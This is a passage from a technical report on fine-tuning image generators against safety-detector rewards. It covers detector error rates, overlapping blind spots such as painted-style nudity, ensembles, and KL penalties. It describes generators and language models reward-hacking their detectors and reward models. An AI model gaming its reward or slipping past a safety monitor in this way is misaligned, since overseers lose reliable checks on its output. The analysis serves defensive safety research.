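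False alarms tend to fall on particular subjects, so in training they skew what the generator produces as well as wasting images. *SHIFT* uses an any-flag rule for evaluation, counting an image from an I2P prompt as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. This inflates the totals somewhat. If the same rule were used as a training reward, it would steer the generator away from ordinary pictures of beaches and swimming pools.

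*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* instead uses NudeNet only in tests for nudity and Q16 only in tests for other kinds of harm. This keeps the false alarms from adding up, but it means only one detector checks each image. Using this split in training would also need care, since a prompt for a violent scene can produce a nude figure that Q16 may not flag.

### How real detectors compare

The most detailed comparison is *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tested five conventional detectors and three models that answer questions about images. The test set had about 10,100 images, half from the web and half made by AI, in 11 categories of harm taken from an OpenAI content policy. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

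Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Sexual content is the only category that nearly all the detectors cover:

| Detector | Image network underneath | F1, real-world sexual images | F1, AI-generated sexual images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.73 |
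| NSFW_Detector | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| NudeNet (yes-or-no version) | Xception | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4V | Not public | 0.87 | 0.83 |

MultiHeaded is the only conventional detector in the table that does better on AI-generated images than on real-world ones, and the only one trained on AI-generated images, 800 of them, all labelled. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real-world images and are less accurate on generated ones. This matters for a safety reward because every image the detector scores during fine-tuning is generated.

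Q16 covers nine of the 11 categories, all except sexual content and spam. Its F1 is 0.78 for shocking images, 0.65 for violence, 0.53 for hate and 0.48 for self-harm. In the hate category, F1 drops from 0.64 on real-world images to 0.34 on generated ones. Part of this drop occurs because about 22% of the real-world images in that category were unsafe, compared with only 10% of the generated ones. F1 falls when unsafe images are rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

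Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for the common pairing of Q16 with NudeNet under an any-flag rule, across the categories the two cover. The pairing widens coverage, but the two detectors mostly look for different things. By their account, NudeNet handles sexual content and Q16 handles almost everything else, so if Q16 misses a violent image, there is no other detector to catch it. The large improvement in the 100-image example came from two detectors looking for the same thing.

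The hate category shows that adding a detector with different errors can greatly increase false alarms. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. If their errors were independent, rejecting every image that either detector flagged would cut the misses to about 4% but also reject 52% of the safe images. The false alarm rate would be lower on everyday prompts, because the researchers found this test's safe images by searching for hate-related terms, which makes them unusually hard to classify. But someone training a generator to avoid hateful images would use prompts close to the boundary between hateful and safe.

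Other measurements suggest the 7.7% miss rate in the invented example is too low. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector missed about 12% of cases on generated images and 21% to 25% on two other sets. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged only 40% of the images people had marked unsafe, largely because the filter focuses on sexual content and the collection included other harms.

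All such figures depend heavily on how the tester sets up the detector. The developers of ShieldGemma-2, a newer safety model from Google, reported a score of 64.2% on the sexual images in *UnsafeBench*. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured it at 76.7% and suggests that the threshold, the prompt wording or the choice of test images could explain the gap. Detectors also differ in strictness. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several with human labels and attributed part of the disagreement to different definitions of acceptable content. An any-flag rule applies the strictest definition in the group, even if the developer wanted a looser one.

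### Do detectors miss the same images?

Four of the five conventional detectors in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP to turn an image into numbers, and three of those are known to add only a small trained component on top. All four miss any detail that CLIP loses. LLaVA, one of the question-answering models, also uses CLIP to read images, so adding it doesn't avoid the problem. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, but it had the lowest F1 for sexual content and was the easiest to fool with small deliberate changes to the pixels.

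Few studies directly measure how often detectors miss the same images. Qu and colleagues report that some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols got past both Q16 and GPT-4V. They count 58 hateful images that both detectors missed, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. By those figures, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the category's 160 hateful images, or about 23, so both detectors could have missed at most about 23 of the same images.

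Their experiment on artistic style is more useful. They examined the sexual images that three detectors had misclassified and found that generated nudity in an artistic style often passed, while realistic nudity seldom did. They then took real-world images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had classified correctly and made versions that looked more and more like paintings, discarding any whose content had changed. All three detectors generally became less accurate as the style grew stronger. The test was small, with 17 original images and 153 variations, but it shows a weakness shared by detectors with different image networks. A generator could exploit this weakness by accident, because it can easily change a picture's style while keeping the picture attractive and faithful to the prompt.

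These three detectors all learned from real-world images, and research on ordinary image classifiers suggests that training data affects how much their errors overlap more than design does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared the errors of pairs of networks and found that training the same network on a very different set of images reduced their agreement more than switching to another architecture did. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) similarly found that the more classifiers differed in their training methods and data, the less their errors coincided. MultiHeaded might therefore complement NSFW_Detector better than its CLIP backbone suggests, because it learned from generated images.

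Two recent papers measured the overlap in errors, though neither tested safety detectors. *LE-GDA* (2026) built groups of classifiers on CLIP's features and divided how often two of them were wrong at the same time by how often that would happen by chance. A ratio of 1 would mean independent errors. With one version of CLIP, the ratio was above 4 both for classifiers that used features from different layers and for a control group that used only the final layer.

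*Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within the same family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

These correlations can be applied to the 100-image example. If two detectors each have miss rate $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses is

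$$m + \rho\,(1 - m)$$

With $m$ at 7.7% and a correlation of 0.53, the second detector misses 57% of what the first one missed, and the unsafe share of passing images falls from 12.5% to 7.5%. With a correlation of 0.67, the unsafe share falls only to 9.0%. Safety detectors may overlap more or less than these models do, but judging by these figures, the half-shared case seems realistic and the fall to 1.1% seems unlikely.

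### Ensembles in language-model training

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization in a setting where they could measure the true reward. They used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement, to label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs, they first reversed 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

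One of the two uses of the ensembles was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picks the one with the highest reward. This showed no overoptimization with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final results were up to about 75% better than the average for a single reward model.

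The other method was PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights and is therefore closer to fine-tuning a generator. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it took a small KL penalty as well, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with an ensemble and caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance considerably. (*GARDO* (2025) links the two ideas for image models, restraining only the samples whose rewards are highly uncertain.)

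Disagreement among the five ensemble members shows why the cautious rules helped. During training on the mean, the variance among members rose to two to three times its starting value, a sign that the language model was finding answers that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, while a fifth usually added little.

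This experiment favours ensembles in one respect. The small reward models were trained on labels from the same large model that later judged the results, so those labels were correct apart from the random noise. But safety detectors can all learn the same error, for instance if the people who label their training images overlook a certain hate symbol.

Eisenstein and colleagues used mostly human labels and reached a less hopeful result. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the reward models were used to choose the best of 16 answers,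 two models with different pretraining gave the highest reward to different answers more than half the time.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Ensembles with separate pretraining also showed the least overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

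The CLIP-based safety detectors resemble the weaker kind of ensemble because they share their pretraining, though they have the advantage of different labelled data. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensemble methods that save memory and computing time by putting several small output layers on one shared network or by training several sets of LoRA weights. These ensembles have the same limitation, because their members all start from one pretrained model.

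The two teams disagree about the best combination rule. Coste and colleagues found the minimum and the variance penalty clearly better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. Neither experiment covers one reason to prefer the minimum for safety detectors, which is that only one detector in a group may be able to recognise a particular harm. The reward models in both experiments all measured the same thing.

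Pretraining the reward models separately still left several ways to game the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their scores didn't diverge, and taking the minimum score or penalizing variance would have done little to prevent them.

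That explanation applies to safety detectors too. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but on images far from their training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and agree. Induced misses are images that the original generator hardly ever made, so they may well be far from the detectors' training data. Disagreement among detectors is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an unfamiliar kind of image is safe.

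Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the same preference data. It revealed more gaming than the judge trained on that data. This suggests that a held-out safety detector also needs separate training data.

### Ensembles in image training

In 2025, Stanford University students used DDPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop generating teddy bears, a harmless test target. The reward was higher when three object detectors were, on average, less confident that the image contained a teddy bear, and when a CLIP score showed a closer match to the prompt. The detectors' average confidence dropped from 0.37 to 0.08, compared with 0.14 for an established method of erasing concepts. With prompts written to bring the teddy bears back, it was 0.18 for the students' model and 0.45 for the established method. Image quality declined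 (FID rose from 99 to about 119), and training took about 14 hours, while the established method took half an hour.

The project shows that an ensemble reward can work in practice, but it gives little evidence about gaming. The students didn't train a generator with only one detector, so nobody can tell whether the other two helped. Their erasure score also came from the same three detectors that supplied the reward, which gives their method an advantage over the one they compared it with. The reward was a plain mean of the detectors' scores, so two detectors can outweigh a third that flags an image.

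*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, compares single and combined rewards. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by diffusion. They trained it with HPS alone (a model of human preference), with Grounding DINO alone (an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are present), and with both.

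Each reward alone improved the qualities it measured and damaged others. HPS led to oversaturated colours and less accurate scenes, and Grounding DINO led to simpler, less attractive pictures. Combining them gave steadier and more balanced gains, although the colours were still too strong. But all the generators, including the one trained on the combined reward, produced the same kind of structural error, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

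To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such an error. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The two rewards have quite different designs and purposes, but neither was sensitive to this kind of flaw, so adding them together couldn't discourage it.

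The researchers then built a third reward, ArtifactReward, for this specific weakness. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model that answers questions about images, and leaves its weights unchanged. Only the question is tuned. The first version simply asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure tries this on about 200 labelled images, collects the ones the model gets wrong, has a language model suggest better wordings, and keeps those that work best. After several rounds the question names particular faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to the two possible answers:

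$$r_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied in two, for an accuracy of 80%. The best existing reward reached 68%. The 80% may be somewhat too high, because the paper doesn't describe the test pairs as separate from the images used to tune the question.

The results of training are better evidence, since a different model, GPT-4o, judged the finished pictures. These are its scores for realism with two sizes of Janus-Pro:

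| Training reward | Realism, 1 billion parameters | Realism, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

On the larger generator, training with either of the older rewards alone, HPS or Grounding DINO, made pictures less realistic, while training with both made them slightly more realistic. Replacing Grounding DINO with ArtifactReward helped much more, and using all three rewards was no better for realism than using HPS and ArtifactReward. Having one reward that could detect this flaw mattered more than the number of rewards. However, adding ArtifactReward to the other two lowered the smaller generator's attractiveness score from 0.60 to 0.52.

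A safety version of this approach would be a detector for one kind of unsafe image that the existing detectors all miss, such as nudity in a painted style. If 200 labelled examples are enough, it would be easy to build. But it would still be a fixed model that makes mistakes, as ArtifactReward did in the 39 pairs where it scored the flawed picture higher, and further training could exploit those mistakes. Someone would also have to notice the problem first, and an induced miss can't be noticed until the generator has begun to produce the images involved.

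## What can a penalty for leaving the reference model prevent in theory?

Unlike a new detector, a KL penalty doesn't require anyone to notice a blind spot first. It lowers the reward when the generator makes images that the reference model would rarely have made, whatever they show, and this includes induced misses. For an ideal, fully trained generator, we can calculate exactly how much protection the penalty gives.

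### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reference model makes image $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the generator in training makes it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the generator comes to favour images that the reference model rarely makes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training with a KL penalty maximises

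$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat of drift, in units of reward. The best possible generator under this objective is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the constant $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

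$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $q$ equals $p^*$. Dymetman writes about language models, but the algebra is the same for images. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same optimum to remove nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion.

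*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an older statistical method that reaches this distribution without training. It generates images from the reference model and keeps each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for being flagged, and $\beta$ at 0.5, this keeps every passing image and 13.5% of the flagged ones. At its best, then, penalised training makes the generator produce the same distribution of images as this imperfect filter.

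Dividing the formula for one image by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\; e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

If the two images earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and they keep their original odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, regard this as a defect because good answers that the reference model seldom gives stay rare. With a fallible detector, however, this is the purpose of the penalty. Their remedy raises the reward of high-scoring outputs that the reference model seldom produces, so that all high-scoring outputs become about equally common. Applied to a safety reward, it would make induced misses more common, along with other rare images that pass the detector.

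### The 100 images under a penalty

The running example starts with 60 flagged, 5 missed and 35 safe images. With a pass-or-fail reward and $\beta$ at 0.5, each passing image gains a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39. The three groups then weigh 60, 36.9 and 258.6, and rescaling them to 100 gives the second row of this table:

| β | Unsafe and flagged | Unsafe and missed | Safe | Unsafe in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
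| No training | 60 | 5 | 35 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 10.4 | 72.7 | 27.3% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 85.2 | 14.8% |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 12.5% |

The penalty doesn't stop existing misses from rising towards 12.5% of the output, because they earn the same reward as safe images.

The penalty does make a difference among generators that always pass. One that keeps the original relative odds among passing images makes each of them 2.5 times as often as before, a divergence of $\log 2.5$, or 0.92 nats. One that produces only the missed unsafe images makes each of them 20 times as often, a divergence of 3.00 nats. Without a penalty, both would earn a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.25, which is below the original generator's 0.40.

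The penalty for a generator that makes only the safe images is 1.05 nats, slightly more than for the one whose output is 12.5% unsafe, so the penalty favors the less safe generator by a small margin.

The penalty works best against induced misses. Suppose the reference model makes a certain kind of unsafe image once in a million tries, and the detector passes it. Under a pass-or-fail reward, no image in this example can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was, so the ideal generator makes this kind at most 2.5 times in a million. A generator that made only this kind would diverge from the reference model by 13.8 nats. The same reasoning applies to noise and grey rectangles if the reference model hardly ever produces them.

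The penalty is much smaller for losing content than for inventing it. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies language models, points out that this form of KL divergence penalises outputs that the reference model finds unlikely, but not the loss of outputs that the reference model would have produced. If fine-tuning removed a tenth of what the generator used to draw for a harmless prompt and kept the rest in the same proportions, the divergence would be only 0.11 nats.

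### When missed images score higher than safe ones

So far, every image that passes has been assumed to earn the same reward, but detectors return graded scores. A detector may give a harmless beach photograph a lower safety score than a painted nude that it wrongly passes. Suppose the missed unsafe images score 0.99 and the safe ones 0.80. The original odds of 5 to 35 are then multiplied by $e^{0.19/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is 1.46, which raises the unsafe share of these two groups from 12.5% to 17%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 45, and the share is 86%.

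If the remaining 60 images score 0.10, the whole output looks like this:

| β | Low-scoring images left | Unsafe share of the other two groups | Unsafe in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 26% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 86% | 86% |

The generator is safest when $\beta$ is about 0.25. With a much weaker penalty, it makes more unsafe images than it did before training, even though the detector no longer flags them. A developer who tuned $\beta$ by the detector's count would therefore keep lowering it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) sets $\beta$ to only 0.01 for text-to-image training, but its reward and its way of measuring divergence differ from those in this example, so the table can't be used to judge that value.

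Capping the reward is one way to restore the protection. If every score above 0.80 counts as 0.80, the missed and safe images get the same reward again, and their odds return to 5 to 35. The cap has to be low enough for ordinary safe images to reach it. With a cap of 0.90 and $\beta$ at 0.05, about half of the images in these two groups would still be unsafe. But a lower cap also gives full reward to more images that the detector scores as less clearly safe, which can include borderline unsafe ones.

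A pass-or-fail threshold also equalises the rewards, but it makes training by backpropagation impossible because small changes in the image don't change the reward. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove a version of this for steering a generator while it samples, without fine-tuning. Their model produces two well-separated clusters equally often, and a step-shaped reward penalises one of them. As the penalty grows, the ideal formula moves nearly all the output to the unpenalised cluster, whereas gradient guidance leaves the split at 50-50.

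Policy gradients can use a threshold to remove small score gaps. This may matter a good deal for GRPO in particular, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different scores, the images get the same advantages whether the gap is 0.19 or 0.01, so a trivial preference for missed images would affect the update as much as a large one.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

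*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more extreme way for the penalty to fail. The paper treats the reward as the sum of true value and an error, and considers heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. It proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, yet provide no more true value than the reference model does.

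A policy can sometimes raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous reward errors. Suppose the share of the reference model's outputs with a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand tries raises its average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.013 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in a million tries gives the same gain with about 0.00003 nats. If the share instead falls as $e^{-t}$, this strategy requires nearly one nat however high the reward threshold, and the penalty can limit it.

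A detector score between 0 and 1 cannot contain enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. They also warn that clipping a reward can misstate the goal when large values are real, as with a trading program's profits. This is less of a concern for a safety score, because treating two clearly safe pictures alike loses nothing.

Developers can accidentally lose the bound, for instance by using the detector's log-odds as the reward instead of its probability. Scores of 0.99 and 0.80 become 4.6 and 1.4, which widens the gap between them from 0.19 to 3.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, this would raise the unsafe share of the missed and safe groups from 17% to 99%, even without a heavy tail.

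How often heavy tails occur is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models for language and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03, a poor trade-off under a KL penalty. They didn't test image detectors.

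Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that true value keeps growing as the penalty weakens. The paper's theorem guarantees this only if the errors are also independent of true value, and the researchers say that real rewards seem to violate that condition. In the graded example, the detector scores unsafe images too high and safe ones slightly too low. That dependence produces the 86%, even though every score is between 0 and 1.

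### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula needs the probabilities of finished images, which diffusion models don't provide, so developers usually penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths instead. Anil and colleagues note that this path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images, and that using it introduces a bias related to the starting noise. Fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but not the random starting noise, so the equal-reward result holds only among images generated from the same noise.

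As an extreme case of this bias, suppose half of the starting noises in the running example lead to 34 safe images, 1 miss and 15 flagged images, and the other half lead to 1 safe image, 4 misses and 45 flagged images. The totals are the same as before. As $\beta$ approaches 0, each half still has to supply half of the output, so 41% of the output is unsafe instead of 12.5%. The bias disappears if the sampler adds so much fresh noise that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise, and Dandapanthula and Boffi describe a schedule with this property. Anil and colleagues prefer to train on images that have passed the filtering procedure, so that the penalty applies to finished images and nobody has to calculate it.

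The formula also assumes a generator that can represent any distribution. Dymetman uses a toy model to show what may happen otherwise. The model writes three symbols, and a sequence passes if the first symbol equals the last, so nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model's choice of third symbol depends only on the second, so it can't learn the rule itself. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single passing sequence, although the penalty was supposed to preserve the odds among all nine.

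The same trade-off arises when a generator's LoRA weights can't remove flagged images cleanly. Suppose the generator can either pass 95% of the time with the original odds intact, at a KL divergence of 0.70 nats, or pass every time by making only existing misses, at 3.00 nats. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.02, the second option scores higher on the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapses to maximising average reward. On that account, the KL term opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it, so its strength needs careful tuning.

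### When the reference model is the unsafe one

In most applications, the reference model is worth staying close to, but here it is the source of the unsafe images, so on an unsafe prompt the penalty pulls the generator back towards them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with an unreliable verifier, describes the KL penalty as a restoring pull towards the reference model's share of bad outputs. This pull can stop a misleading verifier from making the policy produce only bad outputs, but it also stops a good verifier from eliminating them all.

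The effect is worst on the most dangerous prompts. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the detector flags 2.7% of the final output in the running example, where 40% of the original images passed. For a prompt where only 1% passed originally, it would still flag 64%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate $\mu$ and working out the penalty from the reference model's pass rate $a$:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

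A pass rate of 99% requires a $\beta$ of 0.20 in the running example and 0.11 for the harder prompt. Estimating $a$ takes only a batch of images from the reference model for each prompt. But the lower $\beta$ protects less against high-scoring misses on the prompts where the generator is most likely to make unsafe images.

Another option is to penalise drift only on harmless prompts. *SafeText* (2025) follows a similar principle without a detector reward. It retrains the part of the generator that processes the prompt, changing that part's output strongly for unsafe prompts and as little as possible for safe ones. Park and colleagues instead add a restraint at only one stage of denoising. They train on pairs of unsafe and cleaned-up images, and found in early experiments that the KL restraint built into preference training didn't preserve the generator's other abilities well enough. They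 added a second restraint that keeps the generator's prediction close to the original model's, but applies only when the input is pure noise. The image has no unsafe content at that point, so the restraint doesn't interfere with removing it later.

Restricting the penalty to harmless prompts should protect the generator's usefulness, but it gives up the main benefit described above. On unsafe prompts, an all-safe generator and one that makes only induced misses would again earn the same reward. Because all prompts share the same weights, the penalty may still have some effect on unsafe prompts, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The developer also has to sort the prompts correctly, and some that look harmless produce unsafe images. A weaker penalty on unsafe prompts seems better than none.

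A safer reference model would address the problem more directly, provided that its safety comes from a source other than the detector used for the reward, such as the paired safe and unsafe prompts in *AlignGuard*. If 10% of its images were flagged, 5% were unsafe but missed by the detector, and 85% were safe, training with a pass-or-fail reward could reduce the unsafe share to 5.6% at best. If developers had instead made the reference model safer by training it against the same detector, 12.5% of its images might be unsafe but missed and 87.5% safe, and penalised training would preserve that mixture.

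*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back content that earlier safety training had suppressed. A penalty for drifting from a frozen safe reference would rise when this content returned, but only if the training prompts elicited it.

Some methods, including *GARDO*, periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator. This weakens the pull towards the original unsafe images, but the changes accumulate. If each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds multiply an image's original probability by $e^{kr/\beta}$, the same as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. With a pass-or-fail reward, the relative odds of passing images stay the same after every update. With the graded scores of 0.99 and 0.80, five rounds at a moderate $\beta$ of 0.25 give the same result as one round at 0.05, and 86% of the images are unsafe.

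## How well has the reference-model penalty worked in image-model training?

In experiments since 2023, a KL penalty has usually kept a generator's images varied and attractive during training on an imperfect reward. It has also usually slowed the rise of that reward. The experiments below used rewards for aesthetic quality, human preference, legible text, or the number and arrangement of objects. None used a safety reward, so they don't show how many unsafe images the penalty would prevent.

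### Computing the penalty one step at a time

Developers can't calculate the divergence between finished images, so they penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is an upper bound on it. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, wrote this penalty as a sum over steps, since both models start from the same random noise and move one step at a time:

$$\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

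Each term compares two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread $\sigma_t$ but different centres, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. For such a pair, the divergence is just a squared distance:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

To compute the penalty, the training program gives the fine-tuned and reference models the same half-finished image and prompt, subtracts one prediction from the other, and squares the differences. If the developer is training only LoRA weights, this doesn't require a second copy of the generator, since switching off the added weights restores the reference model. The penalty requires a sampler that adds random noise, because with a deterministic sampler $\sigma_t$ is zero and any difference between the predictions would make the penalty infinite.

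The sum of the per-step penalties is never smaller than the drift in the finished images, but it can be much larger. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If fine-tuning shifts the prediction for each number by 1% of $\sigma_t$, the penalty is 0.82 nats per step, or 41 nats over 50 steps. A small change spread across the picture, perhaps a harmless change of style, can therefore be penalized by more than 13.8 nats, the minimum penalty for switching entirely to a kind of unsafe image that the reference model produces one time in a million.

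Fan and colleagues also simplified the update to save computing time. An early denoising step can raise the total penalty directly, by departing from the reference model's prediction, or indirectly, by leading to half-finished images for which the two models' predictions differ more in later steps. They left out the indirect effect and found that training worked well without it. Because of this omission, even a fully trained generator may miss the theoretical optimum, in which images that earn equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other.

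Published values of $\beta$ are hard to compare, and a value that works in one program may do almost nothing in another, because researchers scale both the reward and the divergence differently. Fan and colleagues multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, so one nat of divergence offset 0.001 units of reward. The code in *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averages over 50 denoising steps instead of summing over them, which by itself makes any given $\beta$ 50 times weaker.

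### Early results on preference and aesthetics

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using ImageReward, a model trained on human judgements of how well pictures match their prompts. To test the penalty, they trained the generator with and without it on only one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and scored 50 images from each version. With the penalty, the images scored well on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic measure. Without it, some had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

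Penalties were also tried in supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of images from the original generator and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. One version added a constant to every image's reward, making the weights more equal. This barely improved the pictures, even at high settings. Another penalised differences between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions, as in reinforcement learning. It reduced oversaturation, but at high settings it also lowered the ImageReward score significantly.

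Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the penalty applies. In reinforcement learning, it covers the new images the generator makes each round, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it covers only a fixed set of images. For safety, this matters most for induced misses, because a fixed set drawn from the original generator would contain hardly any of them. A penalty calculated only on that set might therefore miss the drift it was meant to limit.

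The method also worked on larger sets of prompts. On 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. The stable aesthetic scores can't be credited to the penalty, because it was ten times weaker in these runs and no comparison run omitted it.

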